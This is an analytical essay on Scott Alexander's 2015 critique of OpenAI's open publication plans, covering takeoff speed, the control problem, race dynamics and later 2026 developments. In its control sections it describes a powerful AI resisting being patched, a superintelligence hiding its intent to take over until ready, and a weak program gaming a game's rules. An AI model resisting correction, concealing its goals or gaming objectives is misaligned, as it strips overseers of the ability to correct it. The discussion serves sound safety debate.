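# Scott Alexander's "Should AI Be Open?": the 2015 case against OpenAI's openness

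## What was OpenAI promising in 2015, and how did Scott Alexander answer?

Scott Alexander's *Should AI Be Open?* is an essay about whether developers of powerful artificial intelligence should publish their work. Alexander posted it on the blog Slate Star Codex on 17 December 2015, six days after a group of researchers and investors announced OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory that planned to give its results away. He thought the plan was dangerous because, if a powerful enough AI can escape its makers' control, publishing the means to build one lets the least careful developer set the pace of development.

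Alexander is a psychiatrist on the US West Coast, not an AI researcher. He explains in *What is Astral Codex Ten?* that his blog, Slate Star Codex (later Astral Codex Ten), grew out of the "rationalist community", a mostly online group that draws on probability theory, cognitive science and AI to try to tell truth from falsehood. He has stayed involved with AI. In *AI #176 Part 2* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists him among those who worked on Plan A, a proposed scenario for how the world should handle AI from here.

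### The promise

In a launch post on 11 December, written by Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI (2015) described itself as a non-profit research company with no need to earn a financial return. Its co-chairs were Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Donors including Peter Thiel, Reid Hoffman and Amazon Web Services had committed $1 billion, but the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that human-level AI might do enormous good, or enormous damage "if built or used incorrectly". When it came within reach, they wanted there to be a leading institution that would put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. OpenAI would "strongly encourage" its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and would share any patents with the world.

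The founders gave strong encouragement rather than a rule, and they hedged in another place too. They wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". That wording comes from the copy of the post in Conn's *OpenAI Announced* (2015), published the same day for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015), published a day later, includes the same words. OpenAI's current page lacks "safely", as does Alexander's quotation of 17 December. It is unclear who dropped the word, or when. The word hardly amounts to a safety policy, but anyone who knows the launch only through Alexander's quotation will think the founders' written aim a little more reckless than it was.

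Musk and Altman went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy, which Alexander quotes at length. Musk said there were two schools of thought, one favouring many AIs and the other a small number, and that "probably many is good". Altman wanted AI that was freely available to everyone, not a single entity a million times more powerful than any human. He expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence, but said it would be open source, so everyone could use it instead of, say, just Google. People who repurposed the work would not have to share what they made. In the 2015 debate, "open source" meant publishing AI research and code for anyone to use. The later term "open weights" means publishing a trained model's numerical parameters, so that anyone with the hardware can run and retrain it.

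Levy then asked whether OpenAI wouldn't be empowering him if he were Dr. Evil. Musk said the founders had debated that quite a bit. Altman answered that most humans are good and together they contain the bad ones. In the same way, he said, many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, whereas nothing could counteract a single dominant AI that went "off the rails" or fell into Dr. Evil's hands.

The argument that having many AIs makes us safer is more persuasive about malicious users than about AIs that escape human control. Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher on whom Alexander chiefly relies, took up the second case in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He wrote that AIs would not necessarily act in human interests just because there were many of them, much as the existence of many competing modern humans did little for other hominid species. He also wrote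 that if different laboratories all build on the same published design, their AIs may all contain the same flaw.

### The book behind the essay

Alexander refers readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) for the arguments he has no room to make. A superintelligence is an AI much more capable than any human at nearly everything. Making one raises what Bostrom calls the control problem, which is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. He distinguishes this from the political problem of getting the people it empowers to use it for the common good. Musk and Altman talked to Levy mostly about the political problem. Alexander objects that they skipped the control problem, and that nobody can "use" a superintelligence, well or badly, until somebody has solved it.

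How long people would have to solve it depends on how fast AI improves. In a slow takeoff, AI passes gradually through human level and beyond, with time to test each system and adjust. Alexander grants that the world would then probably end up with many roughly equal AIs, the important question would be who controls them, and OpenAI's model would make the most sense. In a hard takeoff, also called a fast takeoff, AI goes from weak to far beyond human level so quickly that people have little time to react. Alexander's example is a toy AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on timing, gives minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one and decades or centuries for a slow one, all counted from human level. Alexander's one-month example falls somewhere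 between Bostrom's fast and moderate cases, so he uses the term more loosely than Bostrom does.

Alexander believed that several of OpenAI's founders had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and their stated aim is close to one of its recommendations. *Superintelligence 28*, from the same reading group, quotes Bostrom's "common good principle", under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. But Bostrom also thought that an international project to build one might warrant almost complete isolation from the outside world, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's openness.

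### The bomb in every household

Alexander opens with H. G. Wells, who foresaw atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free* and expected them to frighten humanity into a world government. Alexander imagines that some elites of the time took the prospect seriously and worried most that the first nation to get the Bomb might rule the world. In 1920 they pool their resources for their own Manhattan Project. Their physicists learn that a bomb needs uranium, which is scarce enough for one country or coalition to corner. They look for a bomb that doesn't need uranium and find one that anybody who understands the principles can build from Model T engine parts. But unless the builder gets it exactly right, it usually explodes on the workbench and destroys the hemisphere. The elites declare victory over atomic despotism and mail step-by-step instructions to every household in the world, and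 within a week both hemispheres are destroyed.

Alexander doesn't spell out what each part of the story stands for, but the parallels are easy to see. The worried elites are OpenAI's founders and donors, and the nation with the first Bomb is Google, or any other company that reaches powerful AI alone. Uranium stands for whatever keeps the technology in few hands, and the instructions stand for published papers and code. The explosion on the workbench is a failure of control. Most of the argument depends on this last parallel, because nobody in the story attacks anyone. Decent people blow up the hemisphere by getting a step wrong. Altman's observation that most humans are good doesn't address such accidents, and with a few hundred million households at work, the first fatal mistake will happen soon.

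The story's ending depends on the premises Alexander built into the bomb: it costs almost nothing, it normally fails catastrophically, and no small accident comes first to warn the neighbours. If the bomb still needed uranium, most households could do nothing with the plans. Bostrom expected shared AI to be partly like that. He reasoned that if every developer had the same algorithms, the main things still separating them would be data and compute, the computing power needed to train or run an AI.

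### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

The second version of the argument is still about carelessness, but it no longer involves bombs. Alexander dismisses Dr. Evil because he thinks that anyone at all having usable control over the first superintelligence would be better luck than we can expect. He instead compares two other doctors. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could get out of control and destroy humanity, and will test for as long as it takes to be confident of its safety. Dr. Amoral wishes nobody harm, but he doesn't worry about any of this and wants to finish first. If Dr. Good finishes first, the AI will protect human values, but if Dr. Amoral does, it will have no concern for humans and will probably cut our future short.

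In a fair fight Dr. Amoral wins, because building an AI is quicker than building one and then spending years testing it. Alexander had hoped that the smartest researchers would see the stakes and join Dr. Good's team, putting it so far ahead that it had time for the tests. Publishing the research removes that lead. Dr. Good's team discovers the basic principles, wisely holds off from building a superintelligence, and puts what it has on the internet. Dr. Amoral downloads the plans, loads them into his supercomputer and switches it on. Dr. Good's researchers have done the hard work for him, and under the terms Altman described to Levy, he would not even have to show anyone what he had built.

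Alexander does not discuss one difficulty with this hope. Researchers like to work where they can publish, Bostrom noted, because publishing builds their reputation, and this preference is probably strongest among the most capable young ones. A Dr. Good who swears the staff to secrecy may therefore lose some of the people who were supposed to provide the advantage. This was a practical concern in 2015, because researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu already routinely presented their latest work at conferences.

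Alexander describes the choice as a trade. Openness lets "the most careless person in the world" set the speed of AI research, but if progress is slow and AIs are easy to control, it also keeps anyone from gaining too much power by owning the only AI. On his blog, he then asks what happens if those conditions don't hold. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of *Should AI Be Open?*, dated the same day, he says he thinks AI will pass from below human level to above it very quickly and will be very hard to control without preparation. The copy probably preserves the earlier wording, since the first reader to comment on the blog quotes a sentence about Wells that now appears only in the copy. The argument in the copy depends on Alexander's forecast, while the blog's version needs only a serious chance that the forecast is right, so a reader who thinks a hard takeoff fairly unlikely can still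 accept the blog's argument.

### The race in numbers

Alexander gives no figures. The ones below are invented to show when publication matters. The timeline starts when Dr. Good has the principles and only testing remains. *T* is the number of months Dr. Good needs for testing, *L* is the number Dr. Amoral needs to rediscover the principles on his own, and *D* is the number Dr. Amoral needs to build the AI once he has them.

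If Dr. Good keeps the principles secret, Dr. Amoral finishes after *L* + *D* months, so Dr. Good wins if *T* < *L* + *D*. If Dr. Good publishes at the start, Dr. Amoral finishes after only *D* months, so Dr. Good wins only if *T* < *D*.

| *T* | *L* | *D* | Principles secret | Principles published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 30 | 1 | Dr. Good wins by 7 months | Dr. Good loses by 23 months |
| 24 | 12 | 1 | Dr. Good loses by 11 months | Dr. Good loses by 23 months |
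| 24 | 30 | 30 | Dr. Good wins by 36 months | Dr. Good wins by 6 months |

Publication always lets Dr. Amoral finish exactly *L* months sooner, but it changes the winner only when *T* lies between *D* and *L* + *D*. In Alexander's story, *L* is 30 and *D* is 1, so rediscovery is slow and construction is nearly instant. If *L* were 12, secrecy would not delay Dr. Amoral long enough to save anyone. If *D* were 30, because building the AI took a lot of hardware and work even with the plans, Dr. Good could publish and still finish the tests in time. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August 2026, Alexander traced the original objection to an assumption about *D*, writing that he and others had pictured AI as "algorithms that could simply leak".

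Alexander thought the danger was greater than a single Dr. Amoral suggests. Under secrecy, Dr. Good has to beat only those rivals who could find the principles for themselves. Publication lets everyone else into the race too, so the *D* that counts is the shortest in the world. Bostrom made the same point, that a large enough pool of near-leading developers will probably contain at least one team willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. His example is a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, build and test after the rest of the AI works. A developer in a close race who stops for those six months may lose the lead to someone less careful. Dr. Good cannot just do the testing earlier, because some of the control work may depend on the details of the finished system.

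Dr. Amoral is an extreme case, and the argument depends on that. Even a selfish developer would put some effort into safety if he believed in the danger, because winning the race is worth nothing if the AI destroys the world. *Superintelligence 28* includes this correction to the usual model, and with it competition produces too little safety rather than none. The same page includes Miles Brundage's view that the simple arms-race model is probably too simple to fit reality well. If customers reward careful firms, or if useful AI has to work closely with people over long periods, then safety and capability may support each other, and some of Dr. Good's 24 months would not be lost time.

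Openness might also shorten the testing. A reader called Daniel argued in a comment on the blog post that a non-profit could publish what it learned about unsafe designs, so that everyone else would have to build safe ones. Bostrom also considered openness about safety techniques plausibly good. This is a sound reason to publish safety work, but a weaker reason to publish everything. If *D* is one month, outside help would have to cut the testing from two years to a few weeks.

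### An act of desperation

The argument so far assumes that Dr. Good is ahead in the race, but in the last part of the essay Alexander doubts that any Dr. Good is. He is puzzled that Musk, Altman and Thiel were behind the project, along with others who had read Bostrom and worried about AI. He hopes that they know something he doesn't or, failing that, that they have made a simple mistake, which such people would soon correct. He fears that the real explanation is the pace of the competition. People in the field had given him the impression that it was heating up, with various Dr. Amorals moving faster than anyone had expected, so that nobody could both keep pace with them and stay careful.

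On this view, OpenAI looked to Alexander like "an act of desperation", a gamble by a Dr. Good who needed to get ahead to make room for at least some safety research. Winning the cooperation of academics and open-source programmers might provide that lead. The gamble makes sense in the worked example when *L* is 12, because Dr. Good then loses even with perfect secrecy and gives up much less by publishing.

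Alexander was guessing at the founders' motives, and he admitted in the comments that he had no good model of why Musk was doing this. He was right that the founders saw themselves as in a race. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first (the message is collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*). This explains why they would start a laboratory, but it doesn't show whether Alexander was also right about why they would give away its results.

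Alexander's greatest fear is that cooperation problems might be too hard for us. Before closing with Malcolm Muggeridge's memory of watching the Second World War begin, he says he still hopes that OpenAI's leaders know what they are doing, that they don't skimp on safety research, and that they have some process for deciding which results not to share too quickly. Altman had told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. OpenAI later qualified this on its website, saying that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns".

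## Which assumptions does the argument need, and how have they fared?

In Alexander's race, publishing the plans is fatal only if three assumptions hold. Takeoff has to be hard, so that the first powerful AI decides the outcome before anyone can deal with its faults. Control has to be difficult enough that an AI switched on without years of testing will probably escape its maker. And published knowledge has to be enough to build the system, because otherwise Dr. Amoral would still have most of the work to do after downloading the plans. In *Should AI Be Open?* Alexander argues at length for the first two assumptions. He takes the third for granted, and it is the one he has since given up.

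### The case for a hard takeoff

Alexander expects a hard takeoff mainly because he thinks one has happened before. Evolution took twenty million years to get from cows with sharp horns to hominids with sharp spears, but only a few tens of thousands more to reach humans with nuclear weapons. He imagines an IQ scale that scores all animals by how much evolutionary work their brains required. Nematode worms score 1, cows 90, chimpanzees 99, *Homo erectus* 99.9 and modern humans 100. The last 0.1 point separates a species that lions often ate from one that has to pass laws to keep itself from wiping out lions. A research programme that climbed this scale at a steady rate would spend nine-tenths of its time reaching cow level and only the last hundredth going from chimpanzee to human.

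Alexander sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level, because the limits on human intelligence look trivial to him. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and faster-growing neurons might raise the risk of cancer. Computers have neither problem. He suggests that researchers may need to do hard design work only up to about the level of a cow. After that, they might reach human intelligence by changing one line of code to set the number of simulated neurons to 100 billion, and superintelligence by adding another zero. He compares this to transport, where inventors took from Mesopotamia to 19th-century Britain to build a vehicle as fast as a person, and then four more years to build one twice as fast.

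The evolutionary timescale is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader called Gbdub commented that a soldier from the siege of Troy could learn to operate a tank. His brain would be much like ours, so much of the progress from spears to nuclear weapons must have come from knowledge that people accumulated over many generations. An AI might accumulate knowledge much faster than we did, but Alexander would need a separate argument for that. Another reader, Ruben, questioned whether the birth canal was what limited the size of human brains. Some researchers think that our brains stopped growing because they use so much energy. A computer with ten times as many simulated neurons would also need more energy, which Alexander didn't take into account.

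### The case for difficult control

The control argument starts from an old programmers' complaint that computers do what you tell them to do instead of what you meant. Alexander notes that Google Maps still occasionally routes people over a cliff, or across an ocean and back on the way to the corner shop, even though it has a fairly simple task, excellent engineers and tens of millions of daily users. A powerful AI might have some equally perverse drive. Even if it worked out that its makers never intended the drive, Alexander sees no reason why it would change.

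Alexander argues that an AI more powerful than its makers might resist being patched, unlike Google's maps. He imagines aliens who land, tell us that they created us, apologise for leaving out a gene that was supposed to make us eat our children, and ask us to line up to receive it. We would fight them, and he thinks a computer with a more goal-directed design would be, if anything, more willing to fight.

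The makers also cannot rely on finding the fault while the AI is still weak. If the path from cow-level to superhuman intelligence is short, a system may behave well in every test at cow level and then become dangerous, because a superhuman AI has many more ways to cause trouble. Alexander still wants as much testing as possible at cow level, because it is the last stage at which testing is safe. Publication shortens this stage, because Dr. Amoral need not wait for the test results.

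### Four combinations

Alexander's conclusion about publishing depends on whether takeoff is hard or slow and whether control is difficult or easy. He barely discusses one of the four combinations.

| Takeoff | Control | Alexander's view of publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | Difficult | The worst case: careless developers release AIs that nobody can correct |
| Hard | Easy | Still unwise: Dr. Evil could overpower a government before it reacted, so he shouldn't have the research |
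| Slow | Easy | The best case for OpenAI: sharing stops a sole owner of AI from gaining too much power |
| Slow | Difficult | No separate argument |

Alexander assumes that slow progress makes control manageable. In his slow-takeoff scenario, he supposes that people will be able to adjust their many roughly equal AIs until they "cooperate well with us". That is plausible if faults show up early and developers stop to fix them. But even if progress is slow, a fault may stay hidden until an AI reaches some particular ability, or commercial pressure may lead developers to leave it unfixed.

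The case for openness is stronger in a slow takeoff than in a hard one, because outsiders have time to find faults and tell everyone about them. But if a serious fault turns up three years after a system's release, nobody can recall the copies, a problem that Alexander's hard-takeoff argument does not depend on.

### Can weak systems teach us about strong ones?

The missing argument about slow takeoff and difficult control appears in a comment by Daniel, the reader who wanted a non-profit to publish its findings about unsafe designs. He thought the control problem depended on whether bugs get worse as programs approach human intelligence, which people could test. In his example, AI is now as smart as a flatworm. If OpenAI builds one as smart as a rat and finds it full of unexpected bugs, the public will have good evidence for regulating the whole field, including private companies. If the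 bugs become milder, there is less to fear.

Alexander replied that the step from rat to human differs in kind from the step from flatworm to rat, and offered an analogy he didn't think he had included in the post. Evolution gave animals an urge to have sex so that they would reproduce. This worked in flatworms, rats, cows and monkeys, and a tester who examined all of them would have approved the design. Then humans became smart enough to invent contraceptives, which let them satisfy the urge without having children.

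This is a good reply because it doesn't depend on speed. The design had worked for a very long time, and observing cows would never have revealed the flaw. Engineers, unlike evolution, can try to foresee something like contraception before anyone invents it, so the analogy doesn't prove that testing is hopeless. Another reader expected evolution to catch up within 10 or 20 generations, as people with a stronger desire for children had more of them. Someone answered that evolution can correct a mistake only if there are survivors.

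Daniel conceded part of the point but noted that weak programs already did something similar. One had won a space-fleet game by destroying its own ships, which satisfied the rules but not their purpose. So researchers can study at least some of these failures early, though they may draw the wrong lesson from them. A reader called Dirdle predicted that each patched bug would count as a victory for OpenAI, and that people would dismiss dangerous bugs in strong AIs because they had seen so many harmless ones fixed in weak AIs.

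Gbdub then asked how Alexander could believe both that animal minds differ in kind and that a hard takeoff might need only more neurons. Gbdub argued that brain size alone doesn't make intelligence, since blue whales have bigger brains than humans but aren't smarter, and a tiny dog is smarter than a cow. Adding neurons to a cow's brain might only produce a very smart cow, and going from a smart human to a godlike intelligence might need another hard change of design. Alexander did not answer in that thread. A reader called stillnotking replied and agreed that size could not be the most important factor, but thought a runaway evolutionary process might produce a takeoff anyway.

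I think a defender could say that Alexander's two beliefs are compatible if ability grows smoothly with size but its consequences change abruptly. For example, apes could become smarter in small steps until one was able to invent the contraceptive. Gbdub's whale example still counts against the idea that size is enough with any design. Later AI has partly supported each side, since developers got far more capable systems by training larger models on more data but also kept improving the designs.

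### The Riemann hypothesis, eleven years later

The AI in Alexander's example also proves the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, in the month before it starts on the ring around the sun. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof found with the company's model Claude (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

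MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge had steered the search, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The result is still astonishing, but it followed other advances. In September OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the most famous in mathematics. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 126 on it in March 2023, its o3 model 147 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 158 in April 2026, a rise of a little under one point a month in both periods. Anyone watching had years to see AI improving, so on this evidence the one-month jump did not happen.

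It could still happen later, and the best evidence comes from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and concluded that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index has been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3.

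METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI itself. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative.

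Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on that assessment, thinks the finding is more alarming than a doubling sounds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats an AI's capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute grows no faster than before, doubling the overall pace requires efficiency to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and experiments, which also need compute. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, the pace of efficiency improvement rises with the square root of labour, so researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra raises the present figure to about ten times. Anthropic staff informally put it at about twelve.

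This could feed on itself, since better AI speeds up the research that makes AI better still. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But the extrapolation holds only if research speeds up faster than new discoveries get harder, and we can't tell from a single doubling whether it will. Progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5 took 37 months. At twice the pace it would take about 18, and the pace would have to double five times to fit it into roughly one month. What Bostrom calls a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, would need much less acceleration.

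It would also be a different kind of takeoff from the one Alexander described. He defined a hard takeoff as a sudden jump in what an AI can do for a given amount of *research progress*. METR's evidence is about research itself speeding up. Fast enough research would leave people little time to react, even if each step brought only an ordinary improvement.

Controlling AI has not become easy since 2015. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), Alexander wrote that nobody yet knows how to align AI, meaning how to make its goals match what its makers intend. He expects that a superintelligence that wanted to take over would understand people very well and hide its intentions until it was ready, and cases like Google Maps and the cliff are no longer his main worry. Testing may also be getting harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities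 are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most useful for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### What the plans leave out

Alexander now says he pictured algorithms leaking because he and other early critics of OpenAI did not yet know enough about compute, training and scaling. If that picture had been right, anyone with a copy of an algorithm could have become "their own frontier lab", meaning a developer of the most capable AI models of the day. In practice, people can use a published model but cannot improve on the frontier with it.

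Raising money, buying chips and running an enormous training job all add to *D*, the time Dr. Amoral needs to build the AI. As the worked example showed, a large *D* can make publication safe. OpenAI found that it needed billions of dollars for compute.

Some readers already suspected this in 2015. Ruben asked under the original post whether early superhuman AI might stay with the few who could afford the hardware and electricity. Another reader, Basium, wrote that people working alone on AI lacked data more than they lacked clever algorithms. Alexander replied to Basium but didn't address the point. Nebu gave Ruben a more substantive reply, arguing that one dangerous AI would be enough, so it is little comfort if only a few people can afford to run one. Expensive hardware reduces the number of possible Dr. Amorals without making the remaining ones careful.

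Knowledge has also mattered more than the revision suggests. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It puts Kimi K2.5, an open-weights model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, at 5.8 × 10²⁴, little more than a quarter as many. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored 148 to GPT-4's 126. Better methods and data must account for much of the difference, though some of it may come from training on the output of stronger models. So *D* is large for anyone who wants to build the best AI of the day, but it shrinks quickly for those who only need the abilities of a few years ago.

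When a developer publishes a model's weights, *D* for that model is close to zero, because anyone who downloads them can skip the expensive training that produced them. Alexander notes that anyone can retrain an open model to do what its makers trained it not to do. His revision is therefore a good defence of publishing research papers and models that are not dangerous in themselves, but a much weaker defence of publishing models that are.

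### Six months of warning

Alexander responds to this last problem by arguing that open models lag behind closed ones. He estimates that the best open models have been about six months behind the best closed ones for several years. If the closed AIs are aligned and the open ones are dangerous, he argues, the closed ones will have six months to warn us, prepare and work out a strategy, and the defenders will keep an advantage afterwards.

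His figure is about right, although the measured lag depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Its latest figure, from 16 October 2026, is six to seven months, but covers only cyberattack and defence skills. The UK's AI Security Institute had put the lag in those skills at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, open models trail by four to six months on tests with public questions and by eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the longer lag may be closer to the truth.

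A six-month delay is useful if the defence is a software update, but even then it can go wrong. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the open model with the best cyber score, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the updates. The defenders had found the flaws first, but publishing the fixes revealed where the flaws were.

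If METR is right about Anthropic and other companies follow, AI will soon improve as much during the six-month delay as it used to in a year, while legislatures and safety researchers may not speed up to match. Alexander writes in the same post that preparing for a superintelligence that wants to take over could require years of alignment research. Six months would then be enough only if the closed AIs were already aligned and could do most of that research themselves.

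## Did the essay underrate the danger from people who control AI?

An aligned AI still takes instructions from someone, and OpenAI's founders worried about who that would be. In the fifth part of *Should AI Be Open?*, Alexander considers the harms they might have wanted openness to prevent. He concludes that none of them is bad enough to justify a higher risk of extinction.

### Monopolists, the rich and Larry Page

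Alexander is not very worried that one company will own software everyone needs. Microsoft once did, and people were terrified that it would use Windows to take over the internet. But Apple and Google outcompeted it, Linux gave users a free alternative, and pirates put each new version of Windows online. Inequality worries Alexander even less. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so he expects most people to get AI much as they got Google's search engine. The rich may pay for premium versions, but he mocks the idea that this would be a disaster.

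Alexander expects that the government would break up or regulate a company that gained enormous power from AI. He thinks officials would probably step in once someone was perhaps a quarter as powerful as they were. In his view, an owner of AI could pass that point before anyone responded only in a hard takeoff, and in that case the research should be kept from malicious people like his "Dr. Evil" anyway.

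The remaining case is a company that takes over in secret. Alexander would prefer constitutional government, but he wonders whether Google's co-founder Larry Page would be such a bad ruler if he had a superintelligence to help him and there was plenty for everyone. He doesn't think this outcome is comparable to the destruction of humanity.

Alexander cites the American monopoly on nuclear weapons as a precedent. He writes that after Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the United States mostly failed to press its advantage and let the Russians steal the schematics, and that now several countries have the bomb and "things are pretty okay". But the monopoly lasted only four years, partly because the secrets leaked. A company's secrets might be much harder to steal if a superintelligence guarded them.

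### Why Dr. Evil would be good news

When Levy asked about Dr. Evil, Alexander joked that the right response was to "cry tears of joy and declare victory". If an AI obeyed Dr. Evil's orders, somebody would have solved the control problem, and we would at least have escaped an AI that does something no human wanted.

A patient who feared cancer may be relieved to have only a broken leg, but still wants the leg set. Alexander accepts this later in the essay, when he says that if a very fast AI stays well behaved, "we actually do have to worry about Dr. Evil". So the joke is a good reason to work on control first, but it doesn't show that who gets the AI afterwards matters little.

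### How likely, as well as how bad

Alexander mostly compares how bad the outcomes are, but the choice also depends on how much publishing changes the chance of each one. Suppose, with invented figures, that publishing raises the chance of extinction from 10% to 12% and lowers the chance of a lasting tyranny from 20% to 5%. The first chance rises by 2 percentage points and the second falls by 15, so publishing is right if a lasting tyranny is more than 2/15, or about 13%, as bad as extinction. If publishing instead raises the chance of extinction to 40%, it is wrong even if a lasting tyranny is as bad as extinction.

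Alexander wrote as if the 40% case were closer to the truth. That was reasonable if anyone with the plans could build the AI, but he has since accepted that the need for compute makes this much harder. Publishing research therefore adds less to the risk of extinction than he thought. It also does less to prevent tyranny, because people who can't afford the chips to compete with Google gain little power by reading its papers.

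His confidence in governments is harder to defend. A company doesn't have to sell its best AI or even announce it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how companies might use their own AI systems to gain abilities that normally belong to states, such as advanced cyberweapons, without the democratic checks. A coup usually needs many conspirators, but a small group with very advanced AI might manage one. Even without a plot, a government might come to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. Officials would probably notice a private army a quarter the size of their own, but they might be slow to break up a company they relied on. Alexander also treats the government only as a check on Dr. Evil and doesn't consider what would happen if Dr. Evil ran it.

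None of this proves that concentrated power would end in disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts this has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the usual ways of correcting it fail. Alexander made much the same demand of OpenAI when he said it needed a far stronger case, but he did little to show that the usual corrections would work.

### Hibbard: how do we know Dr. Good is good?

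Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin who had recently helped launch a petition for transparency in AI, answered Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard 2016). He expected that the first human-level AI would need computing resources that only a few institutions had, and would already use them fairly efficiently, leaving little room for a sudden jump. He added that an AI also needs knowledge, which it can gather only by interacting with the world. He thought openness might help Dr. Evil or Dr. Amoral start a secret project, but that governments could detect the project by its use of resources and shut it down if the public demanded it.

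Hibbard also objected to Alexander's idea of reaching superintelligence by adding a zero to the number of neurons. He wrote that network diameter stays at about 2.6 across mammals whose brains differ in volume by four orders of magnitude. Network diameter is roughly the number of connections a signal crosses to get from one neuron to another. Bigger brains need more connections per neuron to keep it constant, so ten times the neurons would need more than ten times the connections.

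Alexander could reply that if large projects are hard to hide, governments can also find the secret monopolist whom openness was supposed to stop. Finding a project is easier than stopping it, especially if it belongs to another country or to the government itself. Satellite photographs of a data centre also don't show whether Dr. Amoral has tested his AI.

Alexander has less of an answer to Hibbard on regulation. Alexander had trusted the government to pass a complicated rule against anyone who used AI to exploit others. Hibbard thought AI's complexity made it ideal for regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulators. He also doubted that a slow takeoff would produce many equal AIs, because a clever AI earns money that pays for a cleverer one. His greatest fear was that the few winners would use AI to manipulate people through ordinary conversation, much as free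 internet services already sold clients the chance to persuade users.

Hibbard then asked how anyone knows that Dr. Good is good. Alexander makes Dr. Good careful by definition and hopes that the best researchers will join him, but doesn't say how they would recognise him. Hibbard gave the example of Volkswagen, which could misrepresent what its emissions software did because the code was a trade secret. This is a strong argument for inspection, though inspection doesn't require publication. Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring exhaust on the road, without the source code. Outsiders could also test Dr. Good's AI without publishing it for Dr. Amoral to download.

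### Goertzel: openness changes what people build

Ben Goertzel, who worked on the petition with Hibbard and on the open-source AI project OpenCog, replied four days later in *Transparent AGI* (2016), on his blog Multiverse According to Ben. He granted that a particular finished AI might be safer in the hands of a small, well-meaning group. But he thought open development would produce a different AI, whereas Alexander was comparing open and closed versions of the same one. Goertzel expected open development to attract more varied contributors, and no company's commercial goals would bias what they noticed. He admitted that openness made it more likely that a nasty group would get hold of an AI, but he expected fewer disasters from well-meaning groups that had overlooked a flaw, and from companies or armies with narrow aims.

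He also said that a careful elite could always "fork" the open project, meaning copy it and develop the copy to its own standards. Alexander would answer that Dr. Amoral can fork it too, and skip the tests. A more robust public version helps only if careless developers keep the parts that make it robust.

Goertzel accepted a case for secrecy if AI depended on one fairly simple trick and the people who knew it were trustworthy. If AI needed many components and years of gradual improvement, he thought the secrets would leak anyway, since employees change jobs. Alexander's story of plans that anyone can load into a supercomputer fits the first case. The huge training runs of later years are closer to the second, though they use far more hardware than an ordinary open-source project could afford.

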